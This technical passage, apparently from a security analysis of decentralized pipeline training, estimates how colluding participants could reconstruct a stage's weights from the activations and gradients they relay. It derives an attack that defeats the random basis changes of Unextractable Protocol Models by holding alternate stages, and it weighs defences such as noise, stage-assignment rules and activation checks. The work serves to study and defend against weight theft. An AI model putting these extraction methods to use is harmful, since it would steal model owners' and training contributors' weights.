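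The adapted attack makes each step as long as possible without crossing a boundary. If rounded outputs are multiples of s and the two inputs are 2R apart, the estimated slope is off by at most s/(2R). Suppose the outputs are multiples of 0.01 and the true slope is 3. Over a distance of 0.002, the true output rises by 0.006, so the rounded output rises by either 0 or 0.01 and the estimated slope is 0 or 5. Over a distance of 0.2, the estimate is off by at most 0.05.

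The adapted attack succeeded in all six runs with steps of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ between permitted outputs, in five with steps of 8 × 10⁻⁶, and in one with steps of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Noman and colleagues used a loose standard, counting a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average output. Near 1, bfloat16 numbers are 256 times further apart than the 3 × 10⁻⁵ steps. But a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers still gave a useful copy at the bfloat16 spacing, so the limit isn't firmly established.

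Rounding the weights gave much less protection than rounding the outputs. The original attack still worked with 16-bit weights, because the network still returned precise values of a slightly different function. An observer's success therefore depends more on the precision of the traffic than on the precision of a stage's stored weights.

### Do these attacks need 64-bit arithmetic?

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) lists high-precision weights among the requirements of Carlini and colleagues' attack. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues argue that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks rely on high precision, typically 64-bit arithmetic, and on small or simple architectures. They conclude that these attacks don't apply to the larger image classifiers they study, which use 16-bit arithmetic and have layers that widen.

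Rounding to 16 bits hampers attacks that measure slopes over short distances. Abad and colleagues' measurements mostly failed in float16, and Shi and Fu recovered few exact weights from a bfloat16 layer. But Zheng and colleagues extracted whole transformer blocks in both formats, with output errors about twice the rounding error. The feed-forward layers in those blocks widened fourfold.

Their attack avoids dividing small differences by tiny steps. When it separates the attention heads, for example, it uses changes large enough to stand out from the rounding, and the final fit to the block's outputs corrects much of the resulting error. Before it works backwards from outputs to hidden sums, the attack also measures the rounding level by sending eight pairs of sequences for which it can already calculate the hidden sum. It then tolerates errors of up to ten times the discrepancy it finds.

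In bfloat16, output error rose with block size, from 0.54% for the smallest ReLU blocks to 0.66% for the largest, and from 0.65% to 0.82% for gated blocks. The recovered attention weights also became less accurate, but the feed-forward weights became more accurate. The error of the worst ReLU neuron fell from 8.9% to 3.1%, even though the largest block had 32 times as many neurons as the smallest. One likely reason is that each query returned 16 times as many numbers to average the errors over.

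Extraction therefore doesn't always require 64-bit arithmetic, though the older slope measurements do need high precision. Zheng and colleagues used random weights and at most about a million parameters, so their results don't resolve Qaiss and colleagues' doubts about large trained networks. Random weights may be a poor substitute for trained ones. In Qaiss and colleagues' experiments, networks with random weights were harder to extract than a trained one, because their activations either overflowed or shrank towards zero in the deeper layers.

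Their results also support the distinction between recovering exact weights and copying the function. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements of a device's power consumption, and recovered the weights of an eight-layer image classifier one by one. Even 150,000 measurements didn't give every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough for a copy about as accurate as the original. In float16, multiplying an input by a weight or by the next representable number gave the same result for about 25% of inputs. An attacker often can't tell which of the two numbers is the weight, but choosing the wrong one has very little effect on the output.

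### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

The least-squares formula treats errors as independent, but rounding is deterministic. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so an output of 1.003 is rounded to 1 every time, and averaging 1,000 recordings of it still gives 1. When the inputs vary, the true outputs fall at different points between the permitted values, and the rounding errors behave much more like random noise.

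Rounding within a long sum can create a consistent bias. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 0.9 to 256 gives 256 again. If a weight's contribution is always rounded away, the observer will estimate that weight as zero. The copy would still behave correctly on such inputs, because the weight has no effect on the original's output. Graphics cards usually keep running sums in 32-bit precision, which makes this uncommon.

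Errors in the recorded inputs cause a different bias. If the true activations have variance λ along some direction and the recordings contain independent errors with variance u², least squares multiplies the weights along that direction by λ/(λ + u²), and collecting more tokens doesn't help. With u = 0.003, the estimate is too small by about 0.001% when λ = 1, but by 8% when λ = 10⁻⁴. If the observer knows u², subtracting n·u² from each diagonal entry of XᵀX largely corrects the bias.

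An observer at the stage boundary mostly avoids input errors. If stage i−1 rounds an activation before sending it, stage i uses the rounded version, which is exactly what the observer recorded. Input errors matter more inside the stage, where the observer has to calculate the feed-forward part's input from an imperfect estimate of the attention weights.

### Dropout and compressed traffic

Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training and enlarges the others to keep the average the same. With a dropout rate of 10%, a value of 0.9 becomes 0 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time. For outputs with a typical size of 1, this adds an error of about 0.33, over 100 times the bfloat16 error in the running example.

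If dropout acts directly on the output of a linear layer, the observer can recognize and discard the zeros. At a dropout rate of 10%, multiplying the remaining numbers by 0.9 then recovers their original values without error. Dropout inside a block is harder to undo, because later calculations mix the dropped values with others. But many large language models are trained without dropout, so neither an observer nor a defender can assume it will be present.

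Quantization means sending each number as one of a small set of permitted values. With eight bits, equally spaced values covering the range from −4 to 4 are 0.031 apart, and the typical error is 0.009. With four bits, they are 0.5 apart, and the typical error is 0.14. For a linear layer like the one in the running example, the relative error of the weights is about s·√(d/(n − d)), so an error of 1% requires about d·(1 + (s/0.01)²) tokens.

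| Error in the recorded outputs | Typical size | Tokens for a weight error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 rounding | 0.003 | 2,200 |
| Eight-bit quantization | 0.009 | 3,700 |
| Four-bit quantization | 0.14 | 430,000 |
| 10% dropout that the observer can't undo | 0.33 | 2.3 million |
| Random noise as large as the output | 1 | 20 million |

These figures assume equal variance in every direction and errors that behave like independent noise. The second assumption is least certain for four-bit quantization. Even the last figure is less than the number of tokens in three Pluralis-8B training steps, although an observer who controls only a few workers would see a small fraction of those tokens.

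Another kind of compression restricts the activations to a small subspace. *Subspace Networks* (2025) does this by having all blocks write into the same few directions. This adds no errors, but each token gives the observer fewer equations. Suppose a hundredfold reduction in traffic came entirely from sending 20 numbers per token instead of 2,048. The block in the running example would have about 40 million effective parameters instead of 61 million, because its output matrices would write to only 20 directions. With 20 equations per token, the observer would need at least 2 million tokens, or about 490 micro-batches, compared with 29,700 tokens without compression.

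That count assumes the observer can add back the token embeddings that the compressed signal leaves out.

With any of these methods, the copy needs to reproduce only what the stage sends. The next stage never receives the digits or directions that compression removes, so the finished model doesn't depend on them.

### Adding noise on purpose

A stage could also add random noise to its outputs to hide its weights. If a linear layer adds noise a tenth as large as its output, an observer's copy of the weights would be about 10% wrong after one micro-batch. An observer who saw all 8.4 million tokens in one Pluralis-8B training step would reduce the error to about 0.16%. To keep this observer's copy 10% wrong, the noise would have to be more than six times as large as the output.

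Training can't average the noise away as easily as the observer can. Each training step averages gradients over all its tokens, so moderate noise may be tolerable. But the model has to make each prediction from a single noisy pass, and every later layer receives the noise. If six stage boundaries each added the same amount of noise, the total in the residual stream would be about 2.4 times as large as the noise from one boundary. The model could also learn to produce larger activations, which would make fixed noise relatively smaller for both the next stage and the observer. How much noise a language model can tolerate at every boundary is an empirical question, but the observer's advantage grows with each token processed with the same weights.

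Noise gives more protection against an observer with little traffic. An attacker who shares about 2,500 tokens per step with one replica has only about 450 more than the minimum needed to recover the weights. The copy's error would then be roughly twice the size of the noise, and the attacker would have to combine data from several steps while the weights change.

Two neighbouring stages could agree on secret noise that the sender adds and the receiver subtracts. This would not affect training, but a two-sided observer controls the receiver and could subtract the noise too. The method would protect only against a relay or other outsiders, and ordinary encryption already protects against them.

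Zhang and colleagues try to prevent attackers from averaging out the noise by combining it with modular arithmetic. Their layer adds a secret shift s to the input x and returns (x + s)A plus noise, modulo q, where A is the weight matrix. If q is 1, outputs of 0.99 and 1.01 become 0.99 and 0.01, which average 0.5 instead of 1. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the security proof requires the shift's length to be at least 90 times q, so the outputs wrap around many times.

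However, the shift stays fixed, so it cancels when an attacker subtracts one output from another. If the two inputs are close enough and the noise is small compared with q, the outputs differ by less than q/2 before wrapping. For example, if q = 1 and the wrapped outputs are 0.95 and then 0.05, the change before wrapping must be 0.1, not −0.9. This gives the attacker an ordinary noisy linear equation, and they can average the noise over repeated queries. A passive observer would rarely record two inputs that close together, so wrapping would hinder them more. But the next stage would also have to learn from wrapped outputs.

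## Gradients, changing weights and the number of training steps

The number of training steps an attack takes depends on how many tokens the observer sees between weight updates. All recordings made between two updates come from the same weights. The next update changes those weights slightly, so the earlier recordings no longer match the layer exactly.

### Tokens between two updates

*Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) describes two schedules. GPipe updates the weights only after all of a step's micro-batches have passed through the pipeline, so every token in the step is processed with the same weights. PipeDream keeps the machines busier by starting new micro-batches while earlier ones are still in their backward pass. A stage can then update its weights after every backward pass, so each set of weights processes only about one new micro-batch. PipeDream also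 stores older weights so that each micro-batch uses the same weights in its backward pass as in its forward pass. An observer can therefore combine the outputs and gradients of one micro-batch under either schedule.

In Pluralis-8B, a training step contained about 8.4 million tokens, but few observers could have used them all.

| Observer of one middle stage | Tokens per step |
|---|---|
| Sees the traffic of all 15 replicas | 8.4 million |
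| Sees all the traffic of one replica | 560,000 |
| Runs one worker on each side | 2,500 from any one replica |

Recovering a linear layer with 2,048 inputs requires 2,048 independent activations, so in exact arithmetic even the observer with two workers could do this within one step. A single PipeDream micro-batch of 4,096 tokens could also be enough.

### From tokens to steps for a whole block

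Counting equations gave a minimum of about 29,700 tokens for one block of the running example. That is 5% of the tokens one Pluralis-8B replica processed in a step. The observer with two workers would need 12 steps to collect the minimum.

This minimum may not be enough to determine the weights. With fewer equations than unknowns, a range of weights normally fits the data, and even with equally many there may be several solutions. For example, the equations a + b = 5 and a² + b = 7 hold for a = 2 and b = 3, but also for a = −1 and b = 6. Some equations may also repeat information from others. Even if 29,700 tokens did determine the block's weights, the observer would have to solve 60.8 million nonlinear equations, and no one has shown how to do that from ordinary training data.

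A working attack by Zheng and colleagues used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. If that rate held for the running example and each query took one token, the attack would need 16 to 29 million tokens. At 0.5 million tokens per step, roughly the traffic of one Pluralis-8B replica, that is about 32 to 57 training steps.

This extrapolation could be much too high. Larger blocks needed fewer queries per parameter. The paper's formulas give 4.4 million queries, which would be about 0.07 per parameter, or nine steps at one token per query. The attack also does not use gradients or the outputs for earlier positions, which a pipeline observer has.

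The estimate could also be much too low. Many of the queries are sequences of two or seven tokens, so 4.4 million queries would contain roughly 10 million tokens. If the pipeline accepted only sequences of 1,024 tokens and the attacker could use only the beginning of each, the same queries would occupy 4.5 billion tokens, or about 9,000 steps. The attacker would also have to adapt the method to rotary encoding and trained weights. Above all, the estimate assumes that the attacker can choose the inputs and that the weights stay fixed throughout the attack.

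### Equations from the backward pass

The backward pass gives the observer a second set of equations. If a linear layer computes y = xW, then

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)Wᵀ.

The observer sees both gradients, so this equation is also linear in the unknown weights. Suppose W has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and the observer has recorded one token, with input (1, 1) and output (2, 3). Because both inputs are 1, the two rows must add up to (2, 3). If the token's output gradient is (1, 0), its input gradient is (3, −1), which is the first column of W. The two numbers in the second column must add up to 3, so the observer needs only one more weight to know all four.

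In general, let X contain the recorded inputs and G the recorded output gradients, with one row per token. If two weight matrices both fit the data and differ by D, then XD = 0 and GDᵀ = 0. Every column of D must be perpendicular to all the recorded inputs, and every row must be perpendicular to all the recorded output gradients. This leaves

(d_in − rank X)(d_out − rank G)

undetermined numbers, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with both ranks equal to 2,000, that is 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknowns. Without the gradients, it would be 48 × 2,048 = 98,304.

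The weight components that remain unknown map unseen input directions to output directions that had no effect on the loss. They could still matter on new data.

The formula also shows that only one of the two ranks has to be full. For the feed-forward matrix that maps 8,192 numbers to 2,048, the observer would need either 8,192 independent activations or 2,048 independent output gradients. For a square matrix, gradients don't lower the number of tokens needed for full recovery, but they help when the activations miss some directions. The measurements of transformer activations discussed earlier don't show whether the gradients vary in every direction.

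In a complete block, a token affects its own output and the outputs of later tokens that attend to it, so the gradient sent back for that token combines contributions from all of these outputs. The observer therefore has to fit whole sequences instead of individual tokens.

### What gradients reveal about nonlinear layers

For a nonlinear layer that processes tokens separately, the gradient sent back for each token is gJ, where g is the output gradient and J is the Jacobian at that token's input. The observer therefore gets one weighted sum of J's rows per token, with known coefficients, but not all of J.

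In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied a similar leak in services that explain a model's prediction by returning its gradient with respect to the input. For a linear model with one output, this gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals them all.

They also gave a method for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. It works like the critical-point attack, except that the attacker receives each gradient directly instead of estimating it from outputs. The attacker repeatedly halves an interval on a random line until it contains only one switch, then takes the difference between the gradients at its two ends. The attacker needs ordinary outputs only to find the signs.

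With h hidden neurons, this takes a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of inputs d. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries, because each query returns only one number. Like the recovery guarantees for random inputs, the proof requires linearly independent input weights, so it doesn't cover the running example.

Milli and colleagues came closer to passive observation in their experiments. They sampled images at random and trained copies to match both the gradients and the outputs. For a convolutional network that classified digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries when it used gradients, compared with 1,000 when it didn't. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the number of queries from 10,000 to 100. The reduction was only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers.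 Averaging each gradient over slightly altered copies of the image made almost no difference, which suggests that gradients don't have to be exact to be useful.

Gradients help most when the output is small, but a pipeline stage already returns 2,048 numbers per token. The backward pass adds another 2,048, so a pipeline observer who passively records both can at best halve the minimum for the running example's block, to about 14,800 tokens, rather than cut it a hundredfold. Some of the new equations may also overlap with the old ones, which would make the saving smaller.

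An attacker who can choose a ReLU layer's inputs could need far fewer tokens. If the attacker also controls the next stage, they can send back the same output gradient g for two tokens on opposite sides of a neuron's boundary. The difference between the returned gradients is then a multiple of that neuron's 2,048 input weights. Once the attacker has found the boundaries, recovering the whole layer's input weights this way would take 16,384 tokens, two per neuron, compared with about 34 million for measuring full Jacobians.

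The stage calculates these slopes itself, so the attacker doesn't have to divide small output differences by a short step. Rounding still matters, because each neuron contributes only a small part of the gradient. If 4,096 neurons are active and contribute about equally in random directions, each contribution is about 1/64 the size of the total. An error of 0.3% in each gradient would then cause an error of about 27% in the recovered weights. The attacker could reduce this error by crossing the same boundary several times.

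Li and colleagues point out that gradients alone don't determine the signs of ReLU neurons. The clients in their split-learning attacks couldn't see the server's outputs, but a two-sided observer can see a stage's outputs and so doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues also found that gradients don't always improve a copy: when they added gradient matching to training on labelled images, the labels usually dominated, and the gradient matching even hurt the result.

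### How fast the weights change

AdamW, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At each step, it moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. It also shrinks the weight slightly, which is called weight decay.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) estimates the typical change in a weight as

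η√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)),

where η is the learning rate and β₁ determines how quickly the average gradient forgets old values. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9, this is 0.23η. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, show that the weights grow until weight decay balances the updates. From then on, the change per step relative to the size of the weights is about

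√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + (1 − ηλ)β₁)),

where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, as in one of Wen and colleagues' runs. The figures are calculated, not measured.

| Point in training | Learning rate | Typical weight | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before the weights have grown | 0.002 | 0.022 | 2.1% |
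| After the weights have settled | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.65% |
| Late, with a tenth of the learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.022 to 0.071 | 0.065% to 0.2% |

The late figure depends on how far the weights have shrunk since the learning rate fell. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues found that, as expected, the query, key and value matrices grew rapidly at first and shrank as the learning rate fell.

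The formulas treat gradients as pure noise. If gradients consistently point in the same direction, each weight can move by nearly the full learning rate per step, which would change the early weights in the table by about 9%.

Even when gradients are random, successive AdamW updates are similar because each uses a running average of the gradients. In Wen and colleagues' model, updates h steps apart have a correlation of β₁ʰ. With β₁ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for consecutive updates and 0.35 for updates ten steps apart. The weights therefore move in a fairly steady direction over a few steps but change direction over longer periods.

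At the settled rate, the weights would move by about 6.5% of their size in 12 steps, 27% in 100 steps and 54% in 400 steps. In the 32 to 57 steps extrapolated from Zheng and colleagues' attack, they would move by 14% to 20%. An attacker who combined all the responses as if they came from one fixed block could not expect an accurate copy.

Existing split-learning experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Erdoğan and colleagues measured their copies' accuracy by attacking clients that had already finished 20 epochs (full passes through the training data), so the weights were no longer changing. Li and colleagues found consistent gradients in fine-tuning, because the weights were frozen or changed very slowly. They found inconsistent gradients when training from scratch, but they were comparing different epochs. Each epoch contains many steps, so the comparison doesn't show how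 much the gradients change from one step to the next.

### Averaging over several steps

If one step provides enough tokens for a rough estimate of the weights, the observer can average the estimates from several steps to reduce noise. Averaging over too many steps makes the result out of date.

Suppose each estimate has an independent error of typical size s, and the weights drift steadily by δ per step. Averaging k estimates reduces the squared error from noise to s²/k. The average describes the weights as they were about k/2 steps ago, which adds an error of δk/2. The total is

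expected squared error = s²/k + δ²k²/4.

The derivative with respect to k is −s²/k² + δ²k/2. Setting it to zero gives the best window:

k = (2s²/δ²)^(1/3).

For example, if a stage adds noise a tenth as large as a linear layer's output, one micro-batch per step gives estimates that are about 10% wrong.

| Drift per step | Best window | Error after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (early) | 4 steps | 6.5% |
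| 0.65% (settled) | 8 steps | 4.4% |
| 0.065% (late) | 36 steps | 2.0% |

The formula is least accurate for the longest window, because updates that far apart are nearly independent and partly cancel. If rounding is the only source of error and one step gives an estimate within 0.3%, the best window at the settled rate is less than one step, so the observer should use only the latest step.

An observer who doesn't need the latest weights can treat the average as an estimate of the weights in the middle of the window. If the weights drift steadily, the errors from the first half of the window then cancel those from the second half. An attacker who wants the finished model can also wait for the last steps, when the learning rate is low and the weights change more slowly. If the same machines go on to serve the model to users, as Long and colleagues propose, training no longer changes the weights.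 The observer stops receiving gradients but, without further protection, can combine outputs for as long as the service runs.

This kind of averaging doesn't work when one step provides too few tokens for any estimate. The observer with 2,500 tokens per step would have to fit 12 steps together just to reach the minimum number of tokens for a block, while also estimating the changes in the weights.

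### Predicting the updates

The observer can reduce the effect of drift by calculating part of each update. For a linear layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is XᵀG. A token with input (2, 1) and output gradient (0.1, −0.2) contributes a matrix with rows (0.2, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.2). The observer can add up these matrices for all recorded tokens without knowing W.

However, the update may also depend on tokens that the observer didn't see. If 15 replicas average their gradients and the observer sees all the traffic of one, the observer has only a fifteenth of the data. If gradients are mostly noise, that data predicts only about 7% of the variance of the combined gradient. Workers in Pluralis-8B updated their weights from their own data and averaged parameters only occasionally, so seeing all of one worker's traffic would have been far more useful there.

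The observer also cannot see AdamW's running averages. An observer who had recorded every gradient since the start of training could reconstruct them, but one who started later would have to wait for the influence of earlier gradients to fade. With β₁ = 0.9, the average gradient loses 90% of its dependence on earlier values in 22 steps. The average squared gradient takes 45 steps if β₂ is 0.95, and about 2,300 if β₂ is 0.999.

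To estimate a complete block's weight gradients, the observer first needs a good copy of the block, because the calculation requires activations inside it. They can then run the recorded inputs and output gradients through the copy. But a copy that computes the same function may not receive an equivalent update. AdamW adjusts each stored weight separately, so its updates depend on the internal coordinates of the value and output projections. The observer would therefore have to correct the copy regularly using new recordings.

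Imperfect predictions still help. If the observer could predict 90% of each change, the remaining drift would be a tenth as large. The best window would then be about 4.6 times as long, and the error after averaging would fall by a little more than half.

### Estimates by layer type

These figures use the running example's dimensions except where the table gives another width. The step counts assume 0.5 million tokens per step and one token per query. Counts above one step don't account for changes in the weights.

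| Target | Tokens or queries | Steps | Main assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with 2,048 inputs | 2,048 | 1 | Exact values, independent activations | Proved |
| Linear layer with 8,192 inputs and 2,048 outputs, using gradients | 2,048 | 1 | Exact values, independent output gradients | Proved |
| ReLU layer with visible outputs, each neuron on for 1% of tokens | 205,000 | 1 | Exact values, enough independent activations for every neuron | Extrapolated from a proved condition |
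| Hidden ReLU layer, without gradients | 34 million | 67 | Chosen inputs, high precision | Extrapolated from attacks on small networks |
| Gated transformer block with a width of 256 | 268,000 | 1 | Chosen inputs, random weights, no positional encoding | Measured |
| Running example's block, at a constant number of queries per parameter | 16–29 million | 32–57 | Chosen inputs, attack adapted to rotary encoding and shared keys | Extrapolated |
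| Running example's block, using the attack's own formulas | 4.4 million | 9 | The same, with 32 separate heads | Extrapolated |
| Running example's block, minimum from outputs | 29,700 | 1 | Every equation adds information | Equation count, with no known method |
| Four such blocks, minimum from outputs | 119,000 | 1 | Every equation adds information | Equation count, with no known method |
| Running example's block, from ordinary training data | Unknown | Unknown | Passive observation | No published test |

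## Random changes of basis and other defences

Ordinary training changes a stage's weights slowly enough for an observer to combine recordings from nearby steps. Long and colleagues propose Unextractable Protocol Models, a protocol that also changes the weights abruptly and at random while keeping the model's output the same. It is meant to stop a participant from collecting the stages one at a time.

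### How the protocol changes the weights

Suppose a stage sends the activation (3, 2), and the next stage multiplies it by a matrix U with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The result is 3·(2, 1) + 2·(0, 1) = (6, 5). The sending stage then generates a random invertible matrix T, say with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates vectors by 90 degrees. It multiplies its own last weight matrix by T, so it sends (−2, 3) instead. The next stage replaces U with T⁻¹U, which has rows (0, −1) and (2, 1), and the result is still (6, 5). But an attacker who combines the old version of the sending stage with the new version of the next one gets (4, −1).

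In general, if V is the sending stage's last matrix, each change replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, so T cancels in the product VU. The changes accumulate, and both stages delete each T after using it. To connect stages from different times, an attacker needs the bridge matrix, which is the product of all the transforms in between.

Normalization needs an adjustment because most matrices change a vector's length. If T doubles the first number, (3, 2) becomes (6, 2), and RMSNorm would divide by the wrong amount. Long and colleagues therefore give each normalization its own matrix Q, which starts as a random orthogonal matrix (one that only rotates or reflects vectors). Each change of basis T replaces Q with T⁻¹Q. The layer divides by the root mean square of xQ instead of x, and this divisor stays the same after each change because (xT)(T⁻¹Q) = xQ. The normalization gains become part of the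 next weight matrix.

The residual connections also need matrices, because a stage's input and output are now in different coordinates. These matrices depend on the transforms on both sides of the stage, so a stage works only with neighbouring stages from the same time.

### Effect on speed and training

For Llama 3.2 1B, changing the coordinates every 30 seconds while the model serves users adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 changes in 32-bit arithmetic, the model's perplexity had moved by less than 0.01. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. In 16-bit formats, accumulated rounding errors eventually made the model unusable. Keeping a high-precision copy on disk and applying the transforms to that copy solved this.

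Long and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens, changing the coordinates every 0.5 million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, the final loss was within 0.01 of that from ordinary training. Transforms that stretched or shrank vectors by up to about 10% raised the largest model's loss from 3.16 to 4.48. Changing the coordinates every 100 steps made training take 1.6% longer.

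The protocol restricts the choice of training method. A stage can't convert AdamW's average of squared gradients to new coordinates, because squaring loses the signs. The experiments used Muon, which doesn't keep that average. They also ran on single machines, so the overhead on a real network could differ.

### The attacks in the paper

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker who keeps rejoining collects every stage. Let S be the number of stages, R the number of replicas of each, and p the share of all machines that the attacker controls. The attacker then holds a given stage at a given time with a probability of about pR. Participants know the transforms from the periods when they were present, so they can convert weights by one period. The attacker therefore needs all the stages within three consecutive periods. Over T periods, the probability of this is about

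(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

With 20 stages, a million periods and 3pR = 0.15, it is 3 × 10⁻¹¹. New machines must also wait two periods before joining, so an attacker can't quickly switch stages.

An attacker with stages from different times could try to find the bridge matrix M by solving X(t′) = X(t)M, where X(t) and X(t′) are the activations at the two times. This works only if the same inputs passed through the model both times. Long and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the data goes to random pipelines and training changes the weights between the two times. An attacker who held an earlier stage at both times could send the same artificial activations twice, but Long and colleagues expect a check on the distribution of activations to expose this.

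The attacker may not need identical inputs, however. Rotating a set of activations changes the directions in which they spread but not how widely they spread, so an attacker could infer the rotation M by comparing the directions of greatest spread before and after the change. The rotation turns the covariance C into MᵀCM. If all the eigenvalues of C are different, the eigenvectors before and after determine M up to one sign per direction, and the average activation could settle many of the signs. This attack is theoretical, and with 2,048 directions some eigenvalues would be nearly equal, so it would require a great many activations with the same statistics before and after the change.

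Belikov and Fedotov (2026) describe a related leak in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*. In their system, trusted hardware mixes the activations of different tokens before sending them to an untrusted graphics card, to hide users' prompts. Orthogonal mixing leaves the covariance of the activations unchanged. They fix this with non-orthogonal mixing or by adding random vectors to each batch. Non-orthogonal transforms are less practical in Long and colleagues' protocol, because only transforms very close to orthogonal left training undisturbed.

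The other attack in the paper is to fine-tune the mismatched stages until they work together. Long and colleagues simulated this with Llama 3.2 1B, treating each transformer block as a stage from a different time. The combined model began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach the same level from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80%, so the stolen weights saved a smaller share of the computation when the target perplexity was lower.

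These figures apply to one way of using the stolen weights. An attacker could instead freeze those weights and train only the 15 bridge matrices between the blocks. That would cut the number of values to find from about a billion to about 63 million, though it is unclear whether training would find them more easily.

### An observer on both sides of a stage

The paper and its appendices don't cover an observer on both sides of a stage. Its procedure suggests that the changes of coordinates would do little to stop such an observer. The argument below is derived from that procedure, not from experiments.

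At each change, the sending stage generates T and passes it to the next stage. The holder of stage i−1 therefore chooses the transform at stage i's input, and the holder of stage i+1 receives the transform at stage i's output. The protocol requires both holders to delete these matrices but cannot enforce this.

Let A be the product of all the input transforms since the observer started recording, and B the product of all the output transforms. An activation pair that would have been (x, y) in the starting coordinates now appears as (xA, yB), so the observer multiplies by A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ to recover x and y. In the earlier example, multiplying (−2, 3) by T⁻¹ gives (3, 2). The observer converts the output and input gradients back by multiplying them by Bᵀ and Aᵀ. Transforms inside the stage cancel before the output, so the observer can ignore them.

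All the recordings are then in the same coordinates, and the observer can pool them across any number of changes of basis. Only ordinary training still alters the function. The recovered stage also fits the two neighbouring stages the observer already holds, so no bridge matrix is missing.

An observer who joins after the first change has a small disadvantage. The residual connection multiplies x by an unknown matrix instead of passing it on unchanged, so attacks that subtract x from the output would need to estimate this matrix first. If the transforms are orthogonal, the matrix adds about 2.1 million unknowns to the 60.8 million in one block of Llama 3.2 1B. This raises the minimum number of tokens needed, based on counting equations, from 29,700 to about 30,700.

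The protocol protects better against a relay that carries activations but holds no stage. If the stages encrypt the transforms they exchange, the relay can't convert its recordings directly and may have to work with one period at a time.

### Holding every second stage

If an observer can recover the stage between two others, an attacker no longer has to hold every stage. With the same numbers as before, the probability of holding ten alternate stages out of 20 is

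10⁶ × 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³,

or 0.6%. This is about 170 million times the probability of holding all 20.

Eleven sets of ten stages leave no two neighbouring stages missing. An attacker who also knew the tokens entering the first stage and the scores leaving the last could use any of these sets, which would raise the probability to about 6%.

This is only the probability of being in the right places. The attacker would still have to recover ten stages, see the same tokens on both sides of each, and collect enough of them. Three periods in Long and colleagues' training experiments contained 1.5 million tokens, while the formulas for Zheng and colleagues' attack give 4.4 million queries for one block of the running example. Attackers who kept their places for longer could collect more tokens.

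### Rules for assigning stages

The simplest countermeasure is never to assign both neighbours of a stage to the same participant. Long and colleagues mention the stricter option of limiting each participant to a single stage. Someone has to enforce such a rule. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network whose central orchestrator distributes the layers and streams activations between machines, so the orchestrator could also enforce it.

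These rules need almost no computation, but they depend on telling participants apart. One person with two accounts looks like two independent participants, and so do two people who share their recordings. Identity checks would make false accounts harder to create but wouldn't prevent collusion. They would also exclude volunteers who want to stay anonymous.

Random assignment makes it harder for colluding participants to choose their positions. If pR is 0.05, as in the calculation above, they hold both positions next to a given stage about 0.25% of the time. In a pipeline with 20 stages, 18 have a neighbour on each side, so the probability of surrounding at least one of them is about 4%. Frequent reassignment gives the attackers more chances to surround a stage, while permanent assignment lets a successful pair record the stage's inputs and outputs for longer.

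Routing also affects how much they see. The stochastic routing in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) gives faster machines more work, so two machines that are three times as fast as average would share about nine times as many micro-batches as two average ones. Giving every machine an equal share would prevent this but waste the capacity of the faster ones. A coordinator could also limit how often the same two machines handle the same micro-batch.

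### Larger stages

Putting more blocks in each stage increases the number of unknown weights and hides the activations between the blocks, but it also requires more memory. Dolatabadi and colleagues give about 18 gigabytes per stage for a model with four billion parameters, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A stage twice as large would not fit, and many volunteers could not take part.

Fewer boundaries between stages can improve training when the pipeline compresses its traffic. *ResBM* (2026) reports that, with activations compressed 100-fold, the loss of two-billion-parameter models rose as the number of stages increased from two to eight.

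Larger stages make each recovery harder, but they also reduce the number of stages the attacker must hold or recover. If the example above had ten stages instead of 20, the probability of holding them all would rise from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.006. For five alternate stages, the expected number of successful three-period windows is about 76, so an attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### Checks on activations

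Distribution checks can catch an attacker who sends artificial activations. The verifiers in Dolatabadi and colleagues' system compare each worker's activations with a running average, using four measures, including the average difference and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. In the main test, the verifiers caught every worker that sent random numbers or zeros, after about 6.5 training steps on average.

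Verifiers can miss less obvious changes. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they caught none of the workers that added random noise to their activations.

The checks also leave time for a short attack. A verifier bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation, but otherwise only after five violations. Five micro-batches of the running example contain 20,480 tokens, ten times as many as recovering a linear layer requires but far fewer than the 4.4 million queries estimated for recovering a whole block. A banned attacker could return under another identity.

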